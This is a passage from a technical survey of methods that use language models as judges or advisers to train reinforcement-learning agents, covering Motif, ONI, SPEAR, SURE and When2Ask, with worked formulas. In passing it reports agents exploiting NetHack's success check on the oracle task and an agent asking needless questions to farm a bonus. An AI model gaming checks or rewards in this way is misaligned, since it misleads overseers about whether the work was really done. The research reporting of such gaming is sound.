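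Motif works in three phases. In the annotation phase, the system draws pairs of observations from a large set of recorded games and passes their messages to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The prompt instructs the model to describe NetHack, discuss the two messages, and then answer "1", "2" or "none". If the reply contains no clear answer, the system asks once more, and it discards the pair if the second reply is also unclear. The system labels pairs of identical messages "none" without querying the model. The final dataset has 500,000 labelled pairs.

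In the reward-training phase, a small network learns to assign a number to every message. In the last phase, an agent learns to play NetHack by reinforcement learning and receives this number as an intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the game's reward.

The network never sees a numerical score during its training, only preferences. To connect the two, Motif uses a standard formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the network gives two observations the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

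$$P_{12}=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

and the probability that it prefers the second is $P_{21}=1-P_{12}$. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all labelled pairs:

$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\ln P_{12} & \text{if the label is 1}\\[2pt] -\ln P_{21} & \text{if the label is 2}\\[2pt] -\tfrac12\left(\ln P_{12}+\ln P_{21}\right) & \text{if the label is "none"}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the network gives "The door opens." a reward of 2 and "It's solid stone." a reward of 0. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the door is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If the judge preferred the door, the loss is $-\ln 0.88$, or 0.13. If it preferred the stone, the loss is 2.13. If it preferred neither ("none"), the loss is the average of the two, 1.13. The loss for "none" is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, so training will move the two rewards closer together.

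A label of "none" therefore works like half a vote for each message. If a judge compared the same two messages ten times, choosing the first eight times and neither twice, the network's loss would be lowest if it predicted a probability of 0.9 for the first message, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the rewards. If the judge chose the first message all ten times, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. Letting the judge choose neither limits the gap between rewards, and it also means the judge does not have to guess when both messages are uninformative.

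The formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so adding 100 to all of them would change nothing. An agent, however, would behave quite differently if it received an extra 100 at every step. Motif fixes the scale by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It then makes two more changes before the agent receives anything:

$$r^{\text{int}}(m)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{r(m)}{N(m)^{3}} & \text{if } r(m)\ge\epsilon\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

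Here $m$ is the message, $r(m)$ is its rescaled reward, and $N(m)$ is the number of times it has appeared in the episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median, so the lower half of the rewards become zero. This removes noise from doubtful preferences, but it also removes information about bad events. For example, messages about kicking the player's kitten are among the lowest ranked, but once the threshold is applied, the agent gets no penalty for them.

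Dividing by the cube of the count prevents the agent from accumulating unlimited reward by repeating one message. The second occurrence earns an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh. Even endless repetition would earn only about 1.2 times as much as a single occurrence. This would solve the problem of an agent that keeps dropping and picking up the same key. The count was essential in NetHack. Without it, the agent got stuck pursuing weapons and armour, which the language model reasonably favoured, even though the agent had no action for picking them up.

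### What Motif's agents did in NetHack

An agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward achieved a higher game score, the most common measure, than one trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues also tried several novelty rewards and a version of Motif that used no language model and gave every message a reward of 1. None performed nearly as well, so the benefit came from the language model's preferences and not merely from rewarding messages.

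Motif's agent scored more than an agent trained on the score, even though it wasn't trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score went down the dungeon quickly, because it earned points for new levels and the gold it found there, but it met monsters that it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It also received rewards for events that usually lead to something good, such as finding a hidden door. An agent trained on the score has to discover that connection by itself, even though the benefit may come hundreds of steps later.

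Motif's agent also behaved in a way that most players would consider more normal. The player starts the game with a pet, and killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99 per cent of games, compared with about 33 per cent for Motif's agent.

The results were more striking where the game gave very little reward. In two tasks, the game rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone, or with a standard novelty reward added, never succeeded. Motif's agents made substantial progress even without the game's reward. In an easier task, reaching the second level, Motif's agent learned faster, but the agent with the novelty reward eventually succeeded more often. The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character more than five levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human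 demonstrations. Motif combined with the game's reward succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, though mostly by exploiting the way the game checks for success.

On the task of reaching the third level, agents succeeded more often as the Llama 2 judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. This is encouraging for the method, since current models are far more capable than Llama 2.

Users could also steer the agent by adding an instruction to the judge's prompt. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about how to play, an instruction to prefer gold led to 106 per cent more gold, and an instruction to prefer combat led to 150 per cent more kills. An instruction to prefer going down the dungeon led to only 17 per cent more descents. The judge followed these instructions rather literally. When told to prefer combat, it even favoured messages about attacking the pet, which were among the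 least preferred under the usual prompt.

Half a million queries would cost $500 at the illustrative price and take nearly six days if run one after another. Fewer could be enough, since Motif lost little performance with about 100,000 pairs, although it failed with a few tens of thousands.

The number of queries also leaves out the training needed to produce the recorded games. These came from ten runs of a standard agent, each a billion steps long and aimed at maximising the score. The judge never saw the scores, but without those runs it would have had far fewer interesting messages to compare. The recordings must cover the kinds of events that matter, but they don't have to show good play, since Motif still worked well after Klissarov and colleagues removed every pair that included a game scoring above 700. ONI, a later system, avoids the need for prior recordings by learning the reward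 while the agent trains.

The judge needs only one line of text about an event, and is not given the map or the list of possible actions. As a result, the reward for "You kill the newt!" can't depend on whether the player is about to starve, because the message doesn't include that information. In an environment without messages, somebody would first have to write a captioner to describe events in text.

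### A reward written as a program

Reward programs, such as those that the 2023 systems Text2Reward and Eureka produce, need the fewest queries. In Eureka, training an agent with each candidate program takes the most computation. The language model then uses statistics from these training runs, including how each part of the reward changed over time, to write better programs.

To write a useful reward program, the model has to know what the environment's variables mean. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, measured how much this matters for a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o wrote reward programs that used numerical readings of the robot's position. Explaining the environment's functions to GPT-4o raised the resulting agents' success rate from 5 to 76 per cent. PaliGemma, a much smaller model, reached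 72 per cent by judging camera images, with neither the readings nor the explanation. Reward programs can therefore match judgements of images, but only after somebody has supplied the missing knowledge. They also require a model that programs well. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached only 10 per cent with the same explanation, so stronger models may well have raised these figures since.

*ROOT* (2026), a paper on discovering rewards for behaviour that a user specifies, cites a series of successors to the 2023 systems, several of which focus on searching for a good program. RF-Agent uses a tree search, and R\* evolves the structure of the reward and adjusts its parameters. ORSO selects among rewards while the agent is training, to reduce the compute that a full training run for every candidate would take. REvolve uses human feedback to guide the evolution of the programs.

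When an environment has clean, well-documented variables, a program that computes the reward is probably the first thing to try. Writing one that recognises good play in NetHack is much harder.

### Judging compared with acting

The Motif team tried letting the language model play NetHack itself, which might seem simpler than using it to judge an agent. The model made no progress, although the team did not spend long on the prompt. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared acting with judging more broadly, on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and the simulated robot arm. GPT-4o acted directly, with worked examples in its prompt, step-by-step reasoning and several rounds of self-criticism. The judge was a smaller open model, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. Its preferences were used to train a reward model, as in Motif, and an agent learned from the rewards.

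When acting directly, GPT-4o matched the agent trained on the judge's rewards on the web tasks but did much worse in the other three settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini got similar results to GPT-4o. The agents trained on the judge's rewards performed about as well as agents trained on rewards designed by people, averaging 89.9 against 86.3 on a normalised scale.

One explanation is that acting requires knowledge that judging does not. A player choosing "turn left" has to know which way it is facing and what turning will do, whereas preferring "you are carrying the key" to "you are facing a wall" only requires knowing what keys are for. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested the knowledge needed for acting by asking models which of two observations followed a given observation and action, and which of two actions had led from one observation to another. The models did poorly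 on both tests. When a model had to write out the next observation itself, it was right 65 per cent of the time on the web tasks, 28 per cent in Wordle and never in NetHack. This may not be the whole explanation, because the two tests did not fully account for GPT-4o's poor play in Wordle.

The main comparison is not entirely fair to the actor, because the judge's agent could practise and GPT-4o could not. A further experiment therefore trained the language model itself to act. After a million steps in the environment with reinforcement learning alone, it succeeded 9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for an agent trained with a judge. Copying a large set of expert demonstrations brought it to 87 per cent, so a trained actor can outperform the judge's agent if it has enough expert data.

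The paper puts the actor's computation at more than a hundred times the judge's. This ratio is probably too high, because the paper's figure for the judge before the agent starts training, about $7\times10^{12}$ operations, can hardly include labelling a whole dataset. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of PaliGemma, would use that much to process four or five images. The judge is still likely to need less computation, because the network that trains for a million steps is so much smaller.

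These models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable of acting directly, so the gap in Wordle or on a web page may have closed. Speed is a more lasting reason to use a large model as a judge rather than as the agent. A robot may need to make 50 decisions a second, which is difficult for a large model but easy for a small network trained on the large model's preferences.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also compared ways of turning judgements into rewards. Pairwise preferences were the only method that worked in all four settings. Asking for a score from 0 to 5 was almost as good on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack. A likely reason is that a score of 3 has to mean the same thing across thousands of separate queries, whereas a comparison only requires the judge to put two things in order. Text similarity did worst, but the system compared each observation with one fixed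 description of the task rather than with new goals suggested for the situation, as in ELLM, so this was not a real test of ELLM.

In Door Key, a locked-door task on an eight-by-eight grid, the reward model trained on preferences gave high values when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, although nobody had told the judge that these moments were important. The agent learned the task in a fraction of the steps it needed with the environment reward alone.

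Rewards of this kind resemble a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from its current state. Holding the key is valuable because the agent will probably use it to open a door, and the judge's preference reflects this before the agent has ever opened one. In Wordle, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal player. In NetHack and with the robot arm, it correlated more strongly with the value functions of well-trained agents than with those of beginners. The reward gives the agent an early estimate of a state's value, which it would otherwise have to learn from many complete episodes.

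Such an estimate is limited by the judge's understanding of the task. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the judge's preferences became almost useless, but hints about the new rules in the prompt restored them. A robot task, sweeping an object into a hole, needed more than a hint. The agent succeeded only 15 per cent of the time with PaliGemma as the judge, but training PaliGemma further on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o improved the result considerably. In another test, asking the judge to reason before it answered made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, systems like Motif could use one-word answers and avoid most of the computation each query requires.

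MaestroMotif (2025), a successor to Motif, uses a language model for both judging and planning. It starts from plain-language descriptions of several skills, such as exploring a dungeon level or going down the stairs. The language model's preferences provide a separate reward for each skill, and an agent learns the skills by reinforcement learning. The model also writes code that determines when each skill can start, when it should stop and which one to use next. For a new task in NetHack, the model can write new code that combines the existing skills in a different order, while the trained networks still choose the individual moves.

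## Can the reward be learned while the agent trains?

Motif's recordings came from agents that had already trained on NetHack's score. Without such a score, the recordings would come from an untrained agent and mostly show it bumping into walls. A reward model learns very little from comparing such similar recordings, so the designer already needs a workable reward to collect useful training data.

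ELLM needs no recordings, but it queries the language model at every step. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reran ELLM and a similar method, AdaRefiner, using DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. Because of the cost, the runs stopped after 5 million steps, whereas an agent learning NetHack may train for 2 billion steps.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) present a system called ONI in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. While the agent trains, ONI labels a small part of the agent's experience and learns the reward from those labels.

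### A language model that never holds up the agent

ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once, which together produce about 32,000 steps a second. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs on a separate server. When the agent encounters a caption with no label, ONI adds it to a queue. The language model labels the newest caption in the queue, and ONI stores the label in a table. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing, with rewards based on the labels stored so far.

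Zheng and colleagues chose the newest-first order for simplicity, but it also helps an agent that has just reached a new part of the dungeon and needs labels for what it sees there. With an oldest-first queue, the language model could still be labelling messages from hours ago.

Over a run of 2 billion steps, which takes 19 to 20 hours, the language model labels about 810,000 captions, or roughly 12 a second. That is 0.04 per cent of the steps. If the agent had to wait for a new label at every step, the same run would take more than five years. With ONI, the agent keeps 80 to 95 per cent of its original speed: about 30,000 steps a second if the system only stores labels, and 26,000 if it also trains a reward model on them.

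The labelling is less sparse than it looks from the figure of 0.04 per cent, because the same messages recur in NetHack. Once the language model has labelled "You find a hidden passage", the label applies every time that message appears.

### Lookup, classification and ranking

Zheng and colleagues compare three ways of turning the labels into an intrinsic reward. The simplest is lookup. The language model labels each caption as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the agent receives the stored label $H(c)$ whenever it sees the caption $c$:

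$$r^{\text{int}}(c)=\begin{cases}H(c) & \text{if } c \text{ is in the table}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This requires no training, but the agent gets no reward for a useful message until that exact message has been labelled. For example, a label for "You kill the newt!" doesn't apply to "You kill the jackal!".

Classification uses the same labels to train a small network that estimates the probability that a caption is helpful. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The network can generalise between similar captions, such as those for killing a newt and killing a jackal, so it can reward captions that the language model never labelled. To avoid overfitting to the first few labels, ONI trains the network only briefly after each batch of labels until 25,000 have arrived, and continuously after that.

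With either method, finding two gold pieces earns as much as finding two hundred. Ranking can reward the two differently, because it learns a continuous reward from pairs of captions, using the same loss as Motif. Motif could normalise its rewards once, from a finished dataset, but ONI uses a running mean and standard deviation because its dataset keeps growing.

All three versions of ONI divide the reward by the cube of the caption's count, as Motif does. ONI doesn't need recordings or a numerical score, but it still needs a person who knows roughly what the agent should do to describe good play in the prompt. The prompt recommends killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, and the version for yes-or-no labels adds four labelled examples.

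### Results in NetHack

ONI's classification version matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels. It did somewhat worse at finding the oracle, a task that agents can exploit. When the agents trained without any reward from the game, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. ONI did not need the extra billion steps that Motif's recordings required.

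Ranking did not significantly outperform classification, despite its finer scale. Lookup came surprisingly close to both, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the early game, where an agent repeatedly sees the same small fraction of NetHack's messages. A game with more varied captions should favour the methods that generalise.

Zheng and colleagues also reran Motif with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between them on the score and oracle tasks. Model size had mattered a good deal with Llama 2 a year earlier. By 2024, a small model was apparently good enough to judge short messages from the early game.

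A baseline that uses no language model matched or came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks. This simple imitation of ELLM adds up stored vectors for the words in a caption, does the same for a fixed description of the goal, and uses the cosine similarity between the two sums as the reward. It performed this well only when it also divided the reward by the cube of the count. Without that division, it never succeeded on the three tasks with sparse rewards. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a reward needs a language model's understanding of the game.

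Zheng and colleagues looked for a task that does need it by giving each method two opposite goals: collect gold but don't kill monsters, and kill monsters but don't collect gold. The baseline's sum of word vectors ignores word order, so it doesn't capture which verb the "don't" applies to. Its two agents behaved almost identically, while ONI's agents specialised in gold or combat as instructed. The comparison favours ONI a little, because its prompts also included examples relabelled to suit each goal, such as killing a goblin marked as unhelpful in the gold prompt. Even so, the baseline cannot use such examples, and many real instructions include something the agent should avoid.

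### More labels did not help

Zheng and colleagues ran the language model on four GPUs instead of one. It labelled many more captions, but the agents' performance on the score and oracle tasks barely changed. The researchers suspect that many of the labels were redundant. This seems likely because the queue sends common captions to the language model early, so most of the extra capacity goes to rare ones. A label for a caption that appears once in a million steps has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

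In another test, they discarded a random 90 or 99 per cent of the labels before storing the rest in the table. With 1 per cent left, lookup performed far worse, but classification did about as well as before. If the run produced as many labels as the main one, the classifier trained on about 8,000. At a tenth of a cent each, those would cost $8 instead of $810. The test saved no money, since the language model had already produced the discarded labels, but it suggests that a designer with a small budget should work on a reward model that generalises before paying for more queries.

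When ONI learns its reward from rankings, it needs to keep repeated captions, even though this means labelling some of them more than once. Zheng and colleagues tried keeping each distinct caption only once and drawing pairs at random from the resulting list of about 70,000, and the agent failed to learn. It learned well when they kept every repetition, so that common captions came up more often.

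The blank message explains much of this. Most NetHack screens show no text, so the agent sees a blank message more often than any other. But if pairs are drawn uniformly from a list of 70,000 captions, only about one pair in 35,000 includes the blank one. The reward model then has a poor estimate for the most common observation. The error may also affect the rewards for other captions, because ONI sets rewards below the running average to zero, and blank messages dominate that average. If the reward model overrates blank messages, the average rises and useful messages can fall below it.

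### Pairs that the model cannot compare

A query can also be wasted because the language model has no good answer. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a simulated robot arm that learns tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Its system, RL-SaLLM-F, describes two short movements as lists of coordinates and asks the language model which better serves the goal.

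Early in training, both movements usually fail. One might drift upwards and the other backwards and to the left, with neither getting near the button. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. To measure it, they compared the language model's labels with those of a "scripted teacher", a program that picks the movement with the higher task reward. The language model never sees that reward. On the button task, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the teacher's 58 per cent of the time, and the arm did not learn to press the button.

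RL-SaLLM-F therefore queries the language model about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. This raised agreement to 65 per cent, but the arm still failed. The system then prompts the language model to write an improved version of the better movement, again as a list of coordinates from the same starting point. It adds this imagined movement to the training data, labelled as preferable to the real one. It does little harm if the imagined movement is physically impossible, because the reward model only needs to learn which positions are desirable.

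With this addition, agreement rose to 72 per cent and the arm learned the task, although the language model was unchanged. The better reward led the arm to make more varied and more successful movements, which were easier to compare.

The swapped-order check discarded between 34 and 38 per cent of the pairs, depending on the task. On the button task, the results are close to what we would expect from a judge that can tell apart 27 per cent of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest:

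| Button task | Coin-flipping judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the check | 63% | 63% |
| Pairs discarded by the check | 37% | 37% |
| Agreement after the check | 71% | 72% |

If this simple account is right, more than half of the labels that passed the check were still random guesses that happened to agree both times. The account may underrate GPT-4o-mini, because the scripted teacher always picks a winner, even when the difference is trivial. Discarding the conflicting pairs worked better than keeping them as ties.

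Noisy labels were still enough for useful learning. RL-SaLLM-F performed about as well overall as an agent trained on the scripted teacher's labels, and its success rate averaged 75 per cent over six tasks. A training run with a budget of 2,000 comparisons cost about $2.19. The imagined movements were essential, but training became unstable when the system used them without real comparisons. GPT-4o gave clearly better labels than GPT-4o-mini and called more pairs equal, but cost about 20 times as much per token.

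*Preference VLM* (2025) instead tries to identify the unreliable labels and asks a person to correct only those. Both systems still use a model query to get each doubtful label.

### Predicting whether an answer will be informative

SPEAR tries to avoid that payment. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, train a robot arm using a vision-language model, which compares images directly and may decline to answer. Before each query, SPEAR estimates how much the answer would teach the reward model and how likely the vision-language model is to give one. It multiplies the two:

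$$\text{score}(\xi)=D(\xi)\,\Big(\mathbb{H}[y\mid\xi]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{H}[y\mid\xi,\theta]\big]\Big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a pair of movements, $y$ is the label and $D(\xi)$ is the predicted chance of an answer. $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The part in brackets is the expected information gain. A system can estimate it by training several reward models with parameters $\theta$ and comparing their predictions.

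Suppose one reward model gives the first movement in a pair a 90 per cent chance of winning and another gives it 10 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label will show which model is wrong. If both models predict 50 per cent for a pair, the gain is zero because the label can't distinguish between them. If the vision-language model has only a 30 per cent chance of answering, the score of the first pair falls from 0.53 to 0.16.

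*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a simpler and more common rule, which picks the pair whose predicted label varies most across the reward models. Neither rule alone accounts for a judge that declines to answer. SPEAR estimates $D$ with a small network that uses how different the two movements appear and is trained on the answers and refusals so far. SPEAR also spreads each batch of queries over dissimilar pairs, because the highest-scoring pairs are often near-duplicates.

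On six tasks, SPEAR's success rate averaged about 88 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for RL-VLM-F, an earlier system that also learns from a vision-language model's comparisons. Nearly nine-tenths of the gap comes from two tasks, opening a drawer (87 against 11 per cent) and pressing a button (58 against 13 per cent). Better selection explains only part of the gap, because SPEAR also uses a more careful prompt and initially trains the arm with a rough reward program written by the vision-language model. Wu and colleagues added this program because an untrained arm moves aimlessly, and no selection rule can find an informative comparison among such movements. They report that both the selection rule and the early reward are necessary.

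### Uncertain about what?

A reward model can be very uncertain about states that no good agent would visit, and labelling those states would be a waste. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, examined which labels improve the agent. They took recorded steps without rewards, revealed the true reward for a limited number of states, and trained a policy on the resulting data.

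No rule for choosing which states to label was best in every environment. With few labels, it was often best to label the states that appeared most frequently in the recordings. This failed in a world of two rooms joined by a narrow opening, because the recordings rarely included the opening. With half the states labelled, random choice gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1, while choosing by frequency gave 0.2. On a grid beside a cliff, random choice did very badly. The best sets of labels covered the route to the goal, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a mistake, and traps.

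Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, explain part of this pattern mathematically, for the case where a reward model learns from the labels. Under simplifying assumptions, the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return is at most

$$\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

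$\Gamma$ depends only on the recorded steps, so labelling can't reduce it. $\sigma(s,a)$ is the reward model's uncertainty about the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how much to allow for that uncertainty. The formula averages over $d^{*}$, the situations that the best policy would encounter, so uncertainty anywhere else has no effect.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the SURE method uses a substitute. It favours uncertain states from which the current policy can reach states that look valuable. It also gives some weight to states that are common in the recordings, in case the current policy is wrong about what is valuable. The table shows the percentage of states each rule had to label to reach 95 per cent of the return achieved with every state labelled.

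| Task | SURE | Reachability alone | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random, while SURE needed about a nineteenth as many labels. SURE's advantage depends on the target return, however. To reach 80 per cent of the full return, the running robot needed 0.30 per cent of the labels with SURE and 0.36 per cent with random choice.

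Both studies used true rewards, so they don't show how well these rules work when the labels come from a language model that may be wrong or unable to answer. SURE also retrains the policy after each new label. That makes sense if each label requires a laboratory experiment, but if a label costs a tenth of a cent, retraining could easily cost more than the queries it saves. ONI already has more labels than it can use, so a rule that needs less computation and accounts for both uncertainty and frequency would probably suit it better. Zheng and colleagues suggested trying uncertainty but did not test it.

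It is also possible to put too much effort into selection. In a related setting, where the learner is itself a language model, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an uncertainty-based rule with random choice at equal budgets and found little reason to abandon random choice.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, choose observations at random and try to get more out of each query instead. They ask GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images of a robot arm at once. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons, though these are not ten independent judgements. The reward model learns from the whole ranking by treating it as a series of choices. For three images with rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the probability of ranking them in that order is

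$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}\times\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

With two images, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula that Motif uses. On each of three robot tasks, at least one list length roughly matched or beat the pairwise methods, and the best setting had an average success rate of 86 per cent. The best length varied by task, and a designer would have to choose one before seeing the results. Longer lists carry more information per query but are more likely to include images that the model can't tell apart.

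## Can an agent learn when to ask?

The methods for choosing comparisons work on recordings, but an agent that follows instructions has to choose its queries while acting. Once it has seen the key it was looking for, it wastes steps if it keeps searching instead of querying the language model. It therefore has to decide at each step whether a new instruction is worth a query.

### Fixed rules in the locked room

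*Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested three fixed rules for when an agent should query a language model, and a learned rule called When2Ask, in rooms with a locked door. The agent follows one option at a time, such as exploring or going to the key, and a query can replace that option with another.

The most thorough rule is to query the model at every step. The model then receives a caption mentioning the key as soon as the key comes into view. But the agent needs about 26 steps to open the door in the simplest room, and on most of those steps the model repeats the option the agent is already following.

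The agent can make far fewer queries if it asks only when an option ends, either because it has completed the option or because it has spent 100 steps on it. This takes about two queries per episode, but the agent can't react to anything it sees on the way. The exploring option sends it to the top-left corner and then row by row across the room until it has seen everything. If the key appears on the third step, the agent keeps sweeping and may run out of time before it reaches the door.

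An agent that asks at random can make fewer queries only by accepting longer delays. If it queries with probability $p$ at each step, it waits an average of $(1-p)/p$ steps after something important happens, which is one step when $p = 0.5$. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and a new instruction would help at three moments: when the agent sees the key, picks it up and sees the door. With $p = 0.5$, the agent makes about 25 queries and loses about three steps. Querying at 6 per cent of steps would reduce the number of queries to about three per 50 steps, but the agent would lose about 47 steps, nearly doubling the length of the episode. A rule that triggered a query at exactly those three moments would need three queries and lose no steps.

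A fixed rule can also depend on how well the agent is doing. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that asks a person for help only when its results get worse or stop improving for a set number of steps. The agent must wait between questions and can ask only a fixed number in total. This limits the demand on the person, but by the time progress stalls, the agent has already needed help for a while.

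### Agents that learned to ask people

Before researchers used language models as advisers in this way, several groups trained agents to query a simulated person or a store of facts. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, trained an agent to find objects in simulated houses. At each step it could move, declare itself finished, or ask for a better description of its location, a better description of the goal, or an easier subgoal. Each request carried a fixed penalty, which the agent learned to weigh against the benefit of finding the object.

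Nguyen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the trained agent's actions were requests, and that it succeeded two to seven times as often as an agent working alone. It asked for subgoals only after attempting the main goal for a while, and it asked for less information as it got closer.

Learning to ask is harder when the benefit comes late. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Asking for Knowledge*, built grid worlds in which an agent could put short questions to a store of facts. In one task, a toy was hidden in a box and opening the wrong box ended the game. An ordinary agent given the ability to ask learned never to use it, and succeeded 50 per cent of the time, no more often than an agent that couldn't ask. A question brings no reward by itself, so the agent benefits from asking only if it finds the right question and then uses the answer correctly.

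They raised the success rate to 100 per cent by giving the agent a memory for answers, limiting the words it could use in its questions, and adding a bonus for each new fact relevant to the task. In a locked-door task that the agent could solve without asking, these changes reduced the number of steps from 26 to 21. In a text game with many more possible questions, however, the agent seemed to ask unnecessary questions to collect the bonus.

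An agent can also become too dependent on its teacher. *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated robot to search kitchens for an object. The robot could ask whether the object was in view, and if it was, the answer also marked the object's position. The table shows success rates in familiar kitchens with familiar objects.

| Teacher available in training | Success with the teacher | Success without the teacher |
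|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 35% |
| In 25% of episodes | 52% | 41% |
| In 75% of episodes | 72% | 34% |
| Always | 71% | 5% |

Removing the teacher from a quarter of the training episodes prevented the collapse without reducing performance with the teacher in familiar settings. In unfamiliar kitchens with the teacher present, however, the robot that had always trained with a teacher did better than the one that had sometimes trained without it. An agent that queries a language model over a network could collapse in the same way when the connection fails, so it would be sensible for it to practise without the model too.

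These teachers had information that the agent couldn't see. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) shows how much such information can matter. In its household task, a robot has to find out which object the user wants. An agent trained without the ability to ask did little better than one that chose an object at random.

A language model advising on the locked door has no such private information. Its only information about the room is the caption, so a second query with the same caption can add nothing but random variation. This suggests that a query is worthwhile when its answer would differ from the instruction the agent is already following.

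### How When2Ask learns

When2Ask treats the decision to ask as a separate reinforcement-learning problem. At every step, an asking policy receives the agent's observation and current option and chooses whether to query the language model. If it asks, the system sends the model a caption and the agent switches to the option the model returns; otherwise, the agent continues with its current option. The asking policy treats the language model as part of the environment and learns from experience what tends to happen after a query, so the method doesn't require retraining the model or access to its internals.

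Hu and colleagues train the asking policy with PPO to maximise the average value of

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\gamma^{t}r_t-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[y_t=\text{Ask and }\omega_t=\omega_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the environment reward, $y_t$ is the decision whether to ask, and $\omega_t$ is the option the agent follows after that decision. The bracketed term equals 1 if the agent asked and the model returned the option the agent was already following, and 0 otherwise. Each such wasted query incurs the penalty $\lambda$.

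Suppose one agent opens the door at step 29 after two wasted queries, and another opens it at step 26 after 22 wasted queries. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01, their totals are

$$0.99^{29}-2(0.01)=0.747-0.02=0.727$$

$$0.99^{26}-22(0.01)=0.770-0.22=0.550$$

The slower agent does better. Without the penalty, the faster agent would win by only 0.023. It wastes 20 more queries, so any penalty above about 0.0011 per query puts the slower agent ahead. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how many queries a saved step is worth.

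The penalty also determines how confident the agent should be of getting a new answer before it asks. If a new option would raise the return by 0.1 and the model has probability $q$ of providing one, asking is worthwhile when $0.1q>0.01(1-q)$, or $q>1/11$. A designer who wants fewer queries can raise the penalty, but the agent will then miss more of the useful answers.

The agent incurs no penalty for a query that changes the option, even though that query costs as much money as any other. If the model kept switching between two bad options, the agent would never be penalised for asking, and would lose reward only by opening the door late or never.

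When2Ask penalises a missed question only through its effect on the task. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that ask people for clarification, penalises it directly. With a penalty of $c$ per question, the reward is $1-c$ for a necessary question, $-c$ for an unnecessary one, 1 for correctly staying silent and $-1$ for wrongly staying silent. If a question is necessary with probability $p$, the average reward is $p-c$ for asking and $1-2p$ for silence. The robot should therefore ask when $p$ is above $(1+c)/3$, or 40 per cent if $c$ is 0.2. The robot gets feedback sooner than if it had to wait for the end of the task, but somebody has to establish during training which questions were necessary.

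The asking policy in When2Ask is a small neural network. In the grid world, its input is the difference between the current frame and the previous one, which encourages it to ask when something has changed. It has a separate pair of outputs for each option, so it can learn that a newly visible key matters while the agent is exploring but not while it is already carrying the right key to the door.

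### Results in five rooms

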